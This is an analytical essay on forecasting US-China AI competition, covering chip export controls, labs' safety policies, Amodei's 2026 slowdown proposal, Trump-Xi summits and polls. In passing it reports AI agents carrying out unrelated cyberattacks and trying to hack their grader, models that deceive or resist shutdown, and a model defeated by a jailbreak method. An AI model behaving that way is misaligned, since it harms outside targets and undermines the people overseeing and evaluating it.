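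Financial interests explain less of the forecasters' accuracy than one might expect. McElroy and Feng, who had no obvious stake in chip sales, were too confident. Lifton had a stake in mining but judged American dependence correctly. Nvidia, which had the most to gain and earned about 13 percent of its revenue from China, has a mixed record. It was partly right that controls would help Chinese chipmakers. But advocates of selling to China also argued that American chips would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology, and Beijing's refusal of the H200 showed that it would not let access to those chips alone determine whether developers relied on them.

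On November 17, Trump predicted that the United States would have all the rare earths it needs within ten months, according to NDTV Profit's *US Chip Curbs Force Xi To Weigh Response Before Trump Summit*. It is too early to check that prediction, but if he believes it, he has less reason to fear Chinese retaliation, which may have made the November rule easier to approve. Former White House official Rush Doshi offered a different explanation on X, saying that the controversy over Huang drove the rule.

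American fear of retaliation also limits what anyone can learn from these cases. If officials drop the controls they expect to provoke China most, the record will consist mainly of controls they thought were safe. China's restraint after those milder controls would then be a poor guide to how it would respond to a harsher one.

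## What AI developers predicted about rivals, and the September 2026 slowdown proposal

An AI company that holds back a dangerous model has to guess how its competitors will respond, as a government does when it restricts chips. If a competitor releases a similar model, the cautious company loses customers and the world may be no safer. The companies' policies and political papers therefore contain predictions about both American and Chinese rivals. Anthropic's predictions are the easiest to follow over time, because its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called a substantial slowdown untenable in early 2026 but was asking the industry to slow down by September.

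### Safety policies with exceptions for competitors

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a safety framework, a voluntary policy that lists the dangerous abilities the company tests for and the safeguards it will use when a model has them. All three have included some exception that depends on what competitors do.

Anthropic has widened the exception that lets it loosen its limits. Its first policy, from September 2023, allowed this only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent. From October 2024, Anthropic could consider lowering its safeguards if another leading developer had passed, or was about to pass, a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards. It reasoned that its own contribution to the risk would then be small, and it promised to acknowledge the danger and press the US government to act. In February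 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped its commitment to stop training whenever safeguards fell behind. It argued that if careful developers paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace. The new version recommended the strictest measures for the whole industry, but Anthropic did not promise to follow them alone.

OpenAI added a similar clause in April 2025, which lets it adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to first confirm that the risk had changed, announce the adjustment, and stay more protective than the other developer. In February 2025, Google DeepMind wrote that some safeguards protect society only if every relevant developer adopts them, and that its own adoption may depend on whether others do.

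OpenAI's clause depends on a release that has already happened, which outsiders can check. Anthropic's 2024 clause also covered a competitor that was only close to the threshold, so Anthropic would have had to make a forecast. Under both clauses, the company that wants to release a model also judges whether a rival's behaviour excuses the release. The experiments on lawyers and accountants suggest that people in this position can sincerely believe the excuse.

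These clauses also make everyone's restraint depend on the least careful company. Suppose, for illustration, that each of five companies has an independent 10 percent chance of releasing a dangerous model without safeguards in a given year. The chance that at least one does so is 41 percent, and the other four may then relax their own rules. The companies argue that one more such model adds little danger. That is plausible for the risk that terrorists will use a model to design a weapon, since they need only one model, but much less plausible for the risk that a model escapes its developer's control, since every new model could escape.

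Chinese developers already come close to meeting the half of the condition that concerns weak safeguards. Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) reported that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety test results as of the previous year. A US government centre had found that one DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests when testers used a common method of defeating safeguards, compared with 8 percent for American comparison models. If such a laboratory reached the frontier, American companies would have grounds to lower their own safeguards, but Chinese models have not yet been close enough. A large American lead therefore makes it easier for American companies to keep their promises, which is part of Anthropic's case for keeping China behind.

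Companies also revise these policies for reasons other than competition. In a June essay on AI policy, Amodei wrote that when Anthropic gave itself a rigid list of safety requirements, those that mattered little could easily take up 95 percent of its compliance work, while the list left out some of the biggest risks.

### What Anthropic expected of China before September

Anthropic's testimony to Congress in 2025 was mainly about whether China could catch up in AI. Clark (2025), a co-founder of the company, told a House committee in June that the United States must take decisive action to prevail over authoritarian countries in AI. In December, Chhabra (2025), also testifying for Anthropic, told senators that access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools was the most important controllable factor that could let China close the gap.

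In his January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei predicted that if companies in democratic countries stopped or slowed down, authoritarian countries, including China, "would simply keep going." He could not see how anyone would persuade them to stop, because AI was too valuable economically and militarily and nobody had a meaningful way to enforce a deal. He did think democracies could slow down slightly if they denied chips to autocracies for a few years, and use the time gained to build AI more carefully.

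Both of Amodei's reasons are about incentives. In the same essay, he criticised people who argue from incentives alone that powerful AI will seek power and destroy humanity. He thought such clean-sounding arguments often hide assumptions and turn out to be wrong. Predictions about governments deserve the same caution. Nuclear weapons were also extremely valuable, yet the Soviet Union went almost three years without testing any, with no inspectors to enforce the pause. But it kept building them during that time, so the moratorium is only a partial counterexample.

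The May paper predicted that the United States could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028 if it stopped chip smuggling, cut off access to rented foreign data centres and prevented distillation. Anthropic also thought that talks with China about AI safety would go best if America had a large advantage. Gan's model partly supports this, since a bigger gap leaves more time to respond to cheating. But in the earlier invented example, Chinese leaders who expected to lose the race valued a freeze on America's terms only slightly more than racing. A large lead might therefore persuade Beijing to negotiate without getting it to accept the "favorable terms" that Anthropic hoped democracies could obtain.

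In the 2028 scenario that Anthropic's May paper prefers, the United States tightens its controls, its lead over China grows, and it gains leverage over Beijing on AI and trade. China never retaliates. But in the autumn before the paper appeared, China's rare-earth controls had led Washington to suspend an export rule. In *The Race to What?*, a critique of Amodei's later proposal, Bauschard (2026) asks how China would react if the United States obtained the overwhelming advantage he wants. Patell and Guest's answer, that a frightened rival might attack first, is the worst case. New Chinese restrictions on minerals seem more likely, and the May paper doesn't allow for those either.

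Anthropic doubted Chinese claims that chip controls were futile, noting that they came mainly from officials and state media, who were probably trying to influence American policy. It believed Chinese executives who said that a chip shortage was holding them back. Officials do have a reason to bluff, and executives know their own supplies. But one of the executives Anthropic quoted was arguing for importing American chips, and so had as much reason to exaggerate the shortage as officials had to play it down.

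Both of these judgements favoured the controls Anthropic was recommending. That could reflect wishful thinking, but it could also reflect accurate judgement if the controls were working. Figures that don't depend on anyone's word about the controls are better evidence. The paper cites an analysis of company roadmaps which found that Huawei would produce 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027.

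In June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed a coalition of democracies that would share chips among its members and deny them to adversaries. He expected the coalition to grow as the benefits of membership and the disadvantages of exclusion increased, ideally until it included the whole world. The essay does not propose slowing down jointly with China. Amodei wanted regulators to test AI models much as they test aircraft. He said that stricter measures might become necessary, perhaps soon, but that policy should not get ahead of the dangers.

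Toda Peace Institute's *the limits of a coalition of democracies* objects that the dangers Amodei describes, such as a biological weapon designed with AI, would threaten countries both inside and outside the coalition. This is a good reason to want China in an agreement, but it is not evidence that China would join one.

### Why Amodei changed his advice

In July, employees of several AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down AI development, a more modest request than a slowdown itself. Their statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), had 1,171 signatures, including those of OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and an Anthropic co-founder, Jared Kaplan. The Institute for Progress (IFP) later put the number above 1,300. The signatories said that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone.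 Someone who thought only that China might accept a limit could still sign, because the United States would lose little by preparing for an agreement that never came.

On September 12, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* and called for AI companies to improve their models more slowly. He gave two reasons for changing his mind. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors. The second was what he called the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm of AI agents carried out cyberattacks on targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system that graded them. Amodei feared that a similar swarm could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months.

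He also thought that extra time for research had become more useful. When people proposed a pause in 2023, he wrote, models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling dangerous AI. Current models can deceive, cheat and carry out attacks, so researchers could learn a great deal by studying them for longer.

None of this is evidence about China. The two reasons he gave in January for expecting authoritarian states to refuse still applied in September. AI had become even more valuable, and nobody had found a way to enforce a Chinese promise. But his estimate of the danger had risen, and that can justify making an offer even if acceptance seems no more likely. Under the earlier decision rule, slowing down first made sense only if the chance of acceptance was above 29 percent. If growing danger tripled the gain from acceptance and the loss from refusal stayed the same,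 a 12 percent chance would be enough.

Amodei proposed three steps, which companies and governments would not have to take strictly in order:

1. Each leading company gives independent evaluators permanent access, similar to an employee's, so that they can check its training and safety practices. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately, whatever its competitors did.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would need government support, because certain agreements between competitors raise legal problems.
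3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as possible, while taking the difficulty of verification seriously.

The evaluators would help American companies trust each other but would not verify what happens in Chinese laboratories. Amodei's plan therefore addresses the risk that OpenAI cheats much more fully than the risk that China does.

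### Paying for a slowdown out of the American lead

Amodei thought that one or two extra years before AI reached critical levels could greatly reduce the danger, and that a coordinated slowdown need not sacrifice America's lead. Achieving both is hard unless China slows down too. If Chinese developers keep up their speed, delaying American models by a year shortens the lead by a year, whether American companies stop for one year or work at half speed for two.

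By the earlier estimates, the American lead is seven to nine months, which would be too short for a one-year slowdown unless Chinese developers also slowed because they lacked American work to copy. Cutting them off from that work entirely might extend the lead to 13 or 14 months, enough for a one-year slowdown but not a two-year one.

Amodei combined the slowdown with measures against China. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he insisted that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies. He backed restrictions on chips and chipmaking equipment, better protection against the theft of models, and action against distillation. These measures would let the United States and its allies slow down without being overtaken if China refused to take part, but they also give China a reason to refuse.

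In November, Amodei (2026) again described his plan for international coordination, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, as working with China on AI safety while "holding the line on export controls." He called stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because he believed authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. But he said Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

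That promise, unlike the company's written policy, has no exception for competitors. It also conflicts with his reason for not pausing, because authoritarian states could still build AI first if Anthropic stopped. Anthropic gives up nothing by making the promise as long as it thinks safe AI is possible, so outsiders can't tell whether the company would keep it.

### How American companies and the president answered

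Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expressed support soon after the essay appeared. Altman wrote that OpenAI had been discussing the same question for weeks. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, OpenAI also promised to admit independent evaluators. This promise is more informative than the statements of support because an evaluator with an employee's access could report that the company had broken its word.

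Amodei calls his theory of why competitors copy such practices the "Race to the Top." He says that when recruits join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, the other companies become more interested in the practice, "almost without fail." He has an interest in believing this and doesn't say how many times it failed. Still, OpenAI's quick promise fits the theory. The theory hardly applies to China, though, since few of the engineers and customers who choose between Anthropic and OpenAI could put the same pressure on a Chinese laboratory, let alone the Chinese government.

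President Trump rejected the slowdown within days. Kumari (2026), citing Reuters in *AI slow down*, reports that he stressed America's lead over China and said that "whoever wins AI wins." According to Alberto, Altman replied indirectly that Trump could win the Nobel Peace Prize.

On September 24, the day he opened talks with Xi in Washington, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that this was China's position too. The Korea Times' *Trump hails 'truly great friendship' with Xi* (2026) also quotes Xi as saying that the two countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control. Xi's statement is as consistent with support for a slowdown as it is with Trump's claim. Trump may have known more from private talks between officials, but the claim also suited him, because refusing to slow down is easier to justify if the rival would have refused anyway.

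Five days later, Trump and the heads of several technology companies signed a White House accord (IANS, *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*). Each company would monitor its models, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an independent auditor or evaluator, and put a board committee in charge of the process. The signatories included Amodei, Musk, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The accord is voluntary (Mascellino 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

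Amodei's idea of outside evaluators spread across the industry in less than three weeks, but none of the accord's four safeguards limits the speed of AI development. At the signing, Trump said there would be a winner and a loser, and probably no second place. If he believes that, he has little reason to find out whether China would accept an equal deal, because he wouldn't expect an equal outcome to last.

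### How China answered

China responded largely through state media. In a passage Alberto quotes, Global Times called the proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI through "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies" and to exclude China from global AI governance. China Daily had dismissed the slowdown and the chip curbs together.

The complaint about exclusion fits Amodei's June essay better than his September one, which proposed coordination with authoritarian governments. But there is plenty in Anthropic's earlier documents to support the suspicion. The company had told Congress that America must prevail and had recommended locking in a lead of up to two years, and Amodei had proposed a coalition that would deny chips to its adversaries. Chinese distrust of the offer to slow down together therefore needn't be reactive devaluation, because the company had said four months earlier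 that it wanted China far behind.

Suspicion about Anthropic's financial motives also appeared outside China. The Indian Express noted that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public, and Alberto mentions the view that the essay was marketing for the sale. A slowdown that applied to everyone would tend to keep Anthropic and OpenAI in the lead. But Anthropic had also promised, without waiting for its competitors, to give outsiders permanent access to its work, which seems an odd promise if it only wanted to please investors. Commercial motives and real fear would lead the company to recommend much the same policy, so the recommendation alone can't show which was stronger.

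### What Trump and Xi agreed about AI

Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026. After the May meeting in Beijing, Trump said they had "talked about possibly working together for guardrails" on AI, including for biological, nuclear and cyber risks. *President Trump’s AI Leadership is winning support* (Salvador, 2026), an article from a think tank sympathetic to Trump, called this a major step towards agreements.

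The Washington summit in September produced more definite results. Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), an edited version of the White House fact sheet, lists three about AI:

- The two leaders would use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence."
- The two governments set up a dialogue on its risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November.
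- They agreed to establish a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that both governments had announced the incident channel. It reported no major breakthroughs.

Accounts of the Shenzhen meeting on November 19 differ. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported an agreement to establish minimum guardrails for AI safety. In Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi says the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination against AI's safety risks, which sounds more like a hope for future work than an existing agreement. Until either government publishes terms, BigGo Finance's report is weak evidence of a deal.

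BigGo Finance also reported that the two leaders discussed superintelligence without going into a specific definition. Although talks can proceed without one, inspectors checking a limit would need a definition to know which systems the limit covers.

The September measures require very little of either side. A government can answer a call about an AI accident without slowing its companies, opening its data centres or trusting the other's promises. The measures include no cap on training, no inspections and no change to chip controls. Chip disputes were still unresolved after Shenzhen, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

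A communication channel can come shortly before a real limit, as in 1963, when the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a hotline in June and signed the nuclear test ban treaty in August. But the hotline may have contributed little to the treaty, because the Cuban Missile Crisis had given both governments a reason to want both measures. The two AI powers have not been through a comparable crisis together.

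### Whether companies use China to avoid regulation

Critics of the AI industry often say that companies bring up China to escape regulation at home. OpenAI's March 2025 suggestions to the White House for a national AI plan are a good example. The company warned about Chinese competition and asked for relief from state AI laws and for freedom to train models on copyrighted material. Those requests would have saved it money and trouble even without Chinese competition.

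The charge fits Anthropic less well. It warns about China more than most, but it supported AI safety laws in California, New York and Illinois. In June Amodei asked for mandatory third-party testing and for a government power to block dangerous models. In November he also called for speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. The policies Anthropic defends by citing China, such as chip controls and action against distillation, mostly restrict other companies, including its Chinese competitors. Nvidia has cited Chinese competition to argue against the same chip controls. It may be more accurate to say that each company cites China to support the policy that suits it.

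The usual reply is that the competition is real, and even some critics accept this. Bauschard agrees with Amodei that the United States can't simply stop while China continues. But he objects that Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. Bauschard asks which abilities China would lead in, by how much and for how long. He also asks how a slightly better model would turn into military domination when factories, energy and alliances also matter.

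One way to judge the China argument against a rule is to estimate how many months the rule would take off the lead. The argument is strong against a year's delay, which could use up the whole lead. Publishing safety tests or admitting evaluators should shorten the lead far less, and holding finished models back for testing may not shorten it at all, since this also delays Chinese copying. A company that cites China against rules like these needs to explain how they would slow its own work.

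Anthropic predicted in May that a close race would make governments reluctant to regulate AI for fear of falling behind. Trump's refusal in September fits that prediction. But Trump didn't say how large a lead would change his mind, and the people Qian asked in Washington had no clear figure either. If no lead feels large enough, widening the US lead through chip controls will not make US officials more willing to slow down.

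### An essay as a test of what China would accept

Amodei could not make China an offer because he had no power to relax the chip controls, sign a treaty or bind OpenAI. No government adopted his proposal, and Trump had rejected it by mid-September, so Chinese officials never had to consider what they would do if the United States slowed down.

China's reaction is still informative in one respect. After Trump refused, Beijing could have welcomed the idea at almost no risk and left him to take the blame for the AI race, but it did not. The Soviet Union had sought a similar political advantage when it announced its halt to nuclear tests in 1958. China's leaders may have been unwilling to slow down, or worried that others would hold them to their word. They may also have found it impossible to praise a plan that included tighter chip controls.

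Since the last of these explanations is compatible with interest in a different deal, the reaction should change a forecast only a little. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an analyst initially saw a 30 percent chance that China would accept a formal and equal offer. The analyst also thought state media would attack Amodei's essay 70 percent of the time if China would accept, and 90 percent of the time if it wouldn't. The attacks then lower the estimate from 30 to 25 percent. A drop to 5 percent would require stronger evidence than newspaper editorials, such as a diplomatic rejection.

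The new dialogue could provide better evidence. IFP recommends that the US government use its talks with China to develop joint guidelines for managing rapid AI progress and to prepare ways of verifying an agreement. Testing a verification method would require both sides to reveal something about their data centres, so agreeing to a test would be stronger evidence of sincerity than a speech about human control. A Chinese refusal would be harder to interpret. The Soviet Union refused inspections partly to hide its weakness, and China may likewise not want Washington to learn how many chips it has.

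The American side could also test how much chip controls matter to Beijing by making the same proposal with and without an offer to relax them. If Beijing showed interest only when the offer was included, the controls would be the main obstacle. If it showed no interest either way, Amodei's January prediction would look much stronger. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

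## Surveys and public statements as evidence of what China would accept

In May 2024, American and Chinese officials held their only formal talks on AI safety under President Biden. Washington sent technical experts to describe the biggest shared risks, and Beijing sent diplomats who complained about American export controls on AI chips. McGuire's *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* concludes that Beijing sees safety talks as a way to get technology. Xiao's *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026) argues that the main obstacles to cooperation are political, and that avoiding new sanctions and technology restrictions just before talks would help. If Xiao is right, the export controls the diplomats complained about were a real obstacle to cooperation. Analysts disagree similarly about Chinese leaders' public statements.

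### The hopeful reading

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose researchers proposed the US-China coalition to cap AI training, has kept a list of encouraging Chinese statements since April 2026. The October version of the list, *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), has 13 entries. Eight come from Chinese officials and state bodies, or from declarations that China joined. Xi Jinping, for example, told a conference in Shanghai in July 2026 that countries must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control." The other five come from scientists and scholars such as Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, who signed a 2023 open letter calling for a pause in giant AI experiments.

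The warnings about human extinction come from the scientists, while the officials mostly ask for global governance, which China could have without slowing its AI development. In the only entry that records China accepting a specific limit on its own conduct, Xi agreed with Biden in November 2024 that AI should not control nuclear weapons.

Many of the officials were speaking to foreigners, at Davos or the United Nations, where it is easy to praise cooperation. Statements to Chinese audiences are better evidence. In September 2026, China's main standards body for cybersecurity and AI warned that the technology might develop faster than people can anticipate or control, and described models that deceive people or resist being shut down. The newsletter article *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* argues that the scientists' statements are unlikely to be a performance for foreigners,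 because most of its sources are in Chinese and many are speeches to entirely Chinese audiences. Some of the concern is therefore probably sincere. But a government that feared losing control of AI might respond with stricter testing at home and still refuse a treaty.

The scientists' influence is also unclear. Several of them lead the China AI Safety and Development Association, which, according to Carnegie Endowment (2025), calls itself China's counterpart to the British and US AI safety institutes. That gives them a platform, but none of MIRI's entries shows that their advice changed a government decision.

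MIRI set out to collect promising signals, so its list can't show how common they are. In October it added the standards body's September warning but not the attacks on the American slowdown proposal that Chinese state media published the same month. The April version also included an Economist report that a 2024 Communist Party meeting had named AI risks alongside biohazards and natural disasters. MIRI left this out of later versions, although a party document that sets domestic priorities may be better evidence than a speech at Davos.

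Articles in the same newspaper can support opposite forecasts of what China would accept. China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (February 2026) carried an interview in which Zeng said it was better to slow down a bit for the sake of safety. The editors noted that his views were not necessarily theirs, and in September the newspaper dismissed the American call for a slowdown. Zeng had also told China Daily that countries with advanced AI have a greater duty to prevent reckless development of superintelligence. Someone in Beijing could therefore sincerely support a slowdown and still expect the United States to do most of the slowing.

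In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) are hopeful because, they argue, China does not appear to be racing towards superintelligence, "at any rate in public." They see none of the secrecy and technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race, and they quote a researcher who says that almost all the talk of a race has come from people associated with the United States. They worry that this talk could push China into racing.

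The words "in public" matter because a secret programme might leave few public signs. A footnote also cites a 2025 NBC News article with a headline about China starting to talk about superintelligence. A country that isn't racing may still refuse a limit. For example, a government content to stay a few months behind might see no reason to accept inspections. Rendall and colleagues don't predict that China would agree to a cap. They think joint safety research might succeed even if other initiatives fail, so their paper supports a forecast about research better than one about a pause.

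### The sceptical reading

McGuire led American policy on AI and China at the National Security Council under Biden, and was previously the State Department's lead expert on arms control with Russia. He wrote for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, shortly before Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026. He probably knows more about the 2024 talks than most outsiders do. But he served in the administration that held them and wants tighter export controls, so he has reasons to blame Beijing for their failure.

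McGuire predicts that China is "extremely unlikely" to accept any limit that would stop it from catching up, and unlikely to comply with one it did accept. Besides the 2024 talks, he cites leading Chinese military strategists who describe arms control as a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages, and who believe that concessions to the Americans contributed to the Soviet Union's decline. He expects Beijing to treat a limit on AI as arms control. The strategists' writings are useful evidence because the strategists have little reason to reassure foreigners, but the writings don't show what the party's leaders would decide about AI.

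It is hard to think of a Chinese statement that would have changed McGuire's forecast. He acknowledges that Beijing has long wanted a dialogue on AI safety, but attributes this to a desire for technology. If Beijing had refused to talk, he could have cited that as support for his forecast too. He calls the agreement on nuclear weapons sensible, but thinks it probably covers the only military use of AI that both countries would give up.

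McGuire thinks that tighter controls could extend the American lead from eight months to 18 or 24. He predicts that Beijing would then see a deal as being in its interest, provided the deal placed at least modest limits on the United States. This is his one testable prediction, and it would be wrong if the lead grew that much and China still refused such a deal.

### The view from Tsinghua

Xiao, deputy director of the Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University in Beijing, wrote the article three weeks before Xi's September visit to Washington. Xiao writes that the American government wants to discuss shared risks while it expands sanctions and export controls, but also admits that Beijing has not publicly set out a clear agenda for the talks.

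That admission is more informative than the criticism of Washington, which a Chinese scholar can publish at little risk. Wang (2026), in *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate*, argues that China's debate about AI is quiet because of control rather than consent. If so, the lack of criticism from Chinese scholars is weak evidence that they agree with their government's position.

Xiao proposes emergency contact points for AI accidents, a joint technical working group and voluntary lists of unacceptable AI cyberattacks. The first resembles the incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed to set up later that month. Xiao may have correctly judged what Beijing would accept, or known what the two governments were already discussing. None of the proposals would limit the scale or speed of AI development.

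MIRI includes Xiao in its list because of a 2025 article that called for cooperation on existential risks. But in another essay, *Beyond the AI Race*, Xiao says that calls for sweeping frameworks "may be unrealistic" and recommends small steps instead. MIRI's researchers are proposing the kind of sweeping agreement that Xiao doubts.

Tsinghua CISS provides evidence both for and against China accepting AI restrictions. It reports that Chinese and American experts have quietly continued unofficial talks about losing control of AI. But *Beyond the AI race*, its August 2026 article in China Daily, describes a growing perception that China is no longer merely catching up. Leaders who share that view would have little reason to accept a deal that kept China in second place.

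The United States could test Xiao's explanation by easing its restrictions and seeing whether China became willing to discuss firmer limits. The January decision to allow sales of Nvidia's H200 chip was a small step of this kind. Beijing agreed in May to restart the AI dialogue, but it also kept the chips out. In November, Washington tightened its controls again.

None of these authors can say how China's top leaders would decide. The forum post *Local detours on a narrow path* complains that people who design AI treaties tend to treat the signatories as abstractions and rarely ask how China's leaders would receive a proposal.

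### What Americans have told pollsters

Most polling on slowing AI comes from the United States. Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* (2025) reports strong support for a pause, but the question did not specify whether other countries would pause too.

Other pollsters asked about safety rules and speed, and some mentioned China. Gallup asked whether to keep safety rules even if AI developed more slowly. Fox News asked voters to choose between a careful approach and moving fast to stay ahead of countries like China (Balara, 2025, *Voters say go slow on AI development*). *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports on the most direct question, whether voters wanted stricter rules even if China might take the lead. The table also includes two questions from the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority*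 (2026).

| Poll | Sample | Choice offered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verasight | 1,509 adults, July to August 2025 | Support or oppose a temporary pause on AI that can outperform humans at most tasks, until stronger regulations are in place | 67% for, 16% against |
| Gallup | US adults | Keep safety rules even if AI develops more slowly, or develop it as quickly as possible | 80% to 9% |
| Balara | Registered voters, December 2025 | Careful development, or rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China | About 80% to 20% |
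| Swartz | 2,702 registered voters, April 2026 | Stricter rules even if the United States might lose its lead to China, or not | A majority for stricter rules |
| AI Policy Institute | 1,007 likely voters, June 2026 | A temporary ban on more powerful AI, or no regulation | 63% to 17% |
| AI Policy Institute | The same voters | The same ban, or mandatory safety standards | 21% to 66% |

In the last two rows, support for the same ban falls from 63 to 21 percent when people can choose safety standards instead.

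These polls suggest that many Americans would accept rules at home without waiting for China. None of them included a question about a limit that would apply only if China accepted it too. The AI Policy Institute's question about international coordination, which 55 percent supported and 26 percent opposed, was about setting standards with allies.

CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports a September survey of 2,051 adults. Most wanted to slow AI down without stopping it, and most thought the United States must develop it faster than China. Someone who holds both views might want both countries to slow down, or want the United States to hold China back. The two majorities may also be largely different people. If 60 percent held each view, for instance, as few as 20 percent might hold both.

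CISSM, a research centre at the University of Maryland, came closest to asking about a general AI treaty. It asked Americans about a treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons, with an international agency to enforce it. Respondents first read arguments on both sides, including that enemies could gain the upper hand. Support was 74 percent, down from 81 percent in 2024. People may think differently about a limit on AI in general, which would affect far more of the economy.

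Americans' beliefs about China could make them more wary of a joint limit. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports a June survey of 3,488 adults in which 36 percent thought China was ahead in AI and only 12 percent thought the United States was. The published estimates put the United States about seven to nine months ahead. Someone who wrongly believes China is ahead may object that a freeze would keep America in second place. A pre-2025 poll by America's New Majority Project also found that only 4 percent had a great deal of trust in the Chinese Communist Party to comply with an agreement limiting AI.

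Public opinion is also a poor guide to what the US government will do. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), 64 percent of adults thought AI was developing too fast, and slightly under half thought it highly important for the government to compete with China, but the president had rejected a slowdown.

### What surveys in China leave out

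China's authorities often restrict or ban polling, as The Star's *Mainland Chinese see Taiwan positively, won’t retreat from US trade war* (2026) explains, and researchers who get permission choose their questions carefully. One recent survey reached 2,506 people between October 2025 and January 2026, and Carter Center's *Chinese Public Expects to be Treated as Equals in Trade* (2026) reports that respondents expected equal treatment from the United States. The published findings are about trade, but if respondents feel the same about AI, a deal that gave China a smaller share would be unpopular.

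Other surveys measure enthusiasm for AI. In an Edelman survey reported in Semafor's *China’s trust of AI is higher than the US’* (2025), 54 percent of Chinese respondents and 17 percent of Americans said they embraced greater use of AI. Asterisk's *China's Last Bus* warns that optimism and fear can look identical to outsiders among people who lived through the mass layoffs of the 1990s. Enthusiasm is also weak evidence of what limits on AI people would accept, because they can welcome a technology and still want strict rules for it.

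The closest Chinese evidence on a pause is an April 2024 poll of 1,028 students at Tsinghua and Peking universities. Jamestown Foundation's *Survey* reports that 35 percent agreed with a worldwide six-month pause and 43 percent disagreed. Because the pause would have been worldwide, the students who disagreed probably did not do so for fear that the Americans would carry on. An American poll in 2023 found about 60 percent support for a similar pause, but it sampled the general public rather than students at elite universities.

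Many of the students did want cooperation. According to a forum summary of the *Survey*, 60.7 percent thought AI would not be developed safely unless China and the United States worked together. The students also ranked AI as the least likely of the listed causes of human extinction, which may explain why many wanted cooperation without a pause. Some of them may go on to advise the government, but their answers are more than two years old and AI has changed a great deal since.

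No survey from 2025 or 2026 appears to have asked the Chinese public, officials or AI experts whether they would accept a limit on AI if the United States accepted the same one. None appears to have asked people in either country what limits they thought the other side would accept. Forecasters who describe what "the Chinese" think about a joint pause therefore rely on speeches and surveys about other subjects.

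### China's record in nuclear talks

Nuclear talks show how Beijing responds when Washington asks for limits on a technology in which China is behind. New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian strategic nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026, and Trump wanted three-way talks on "denuclearisation." When he, Xi and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen on November 19, they reaffirmed that nobody can win a nuclear war and agreed to hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. *From declaration to feasibility*, published by the European think tank ECFR, calls this language modest and non-committal.

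Chinese officials have long argued that the United States and Russia should cut their nuclear arsenals first because theirs are much larger. Zeng's remark about the greater duty of countries with advanced AI follows similar reasoning. China and the United States held consultations on arms control in November 2023 but made little progress, and China later suspended them over American arms sales to Taiwan. Talks about AI could also end for reasons unrelated to AI.

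China has been more cooperative when it did not have to commit itself. It has rejected calls for new agreements to give notice of missile launches, yet it voluntarily notified the United States and other countries of two ballistic missile tests in the Pacific in 2024 and 2026. A forecaster should therefore ask separately whether China would do something and whether it would formally promise to keep doing it. For example, Chinese developers might publish more safety tests even if Beijing refused a treaty requiring them to do so.

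ECFR also suggests that China might accept a voluntary limit of 700 deployed missiles and bombers, since it is unlikely to exceed that number anyway. The AI equivalent would be a cap on training that only American companies were close to reaching. China might accept such a cap, but the US government would be hard to persuade.

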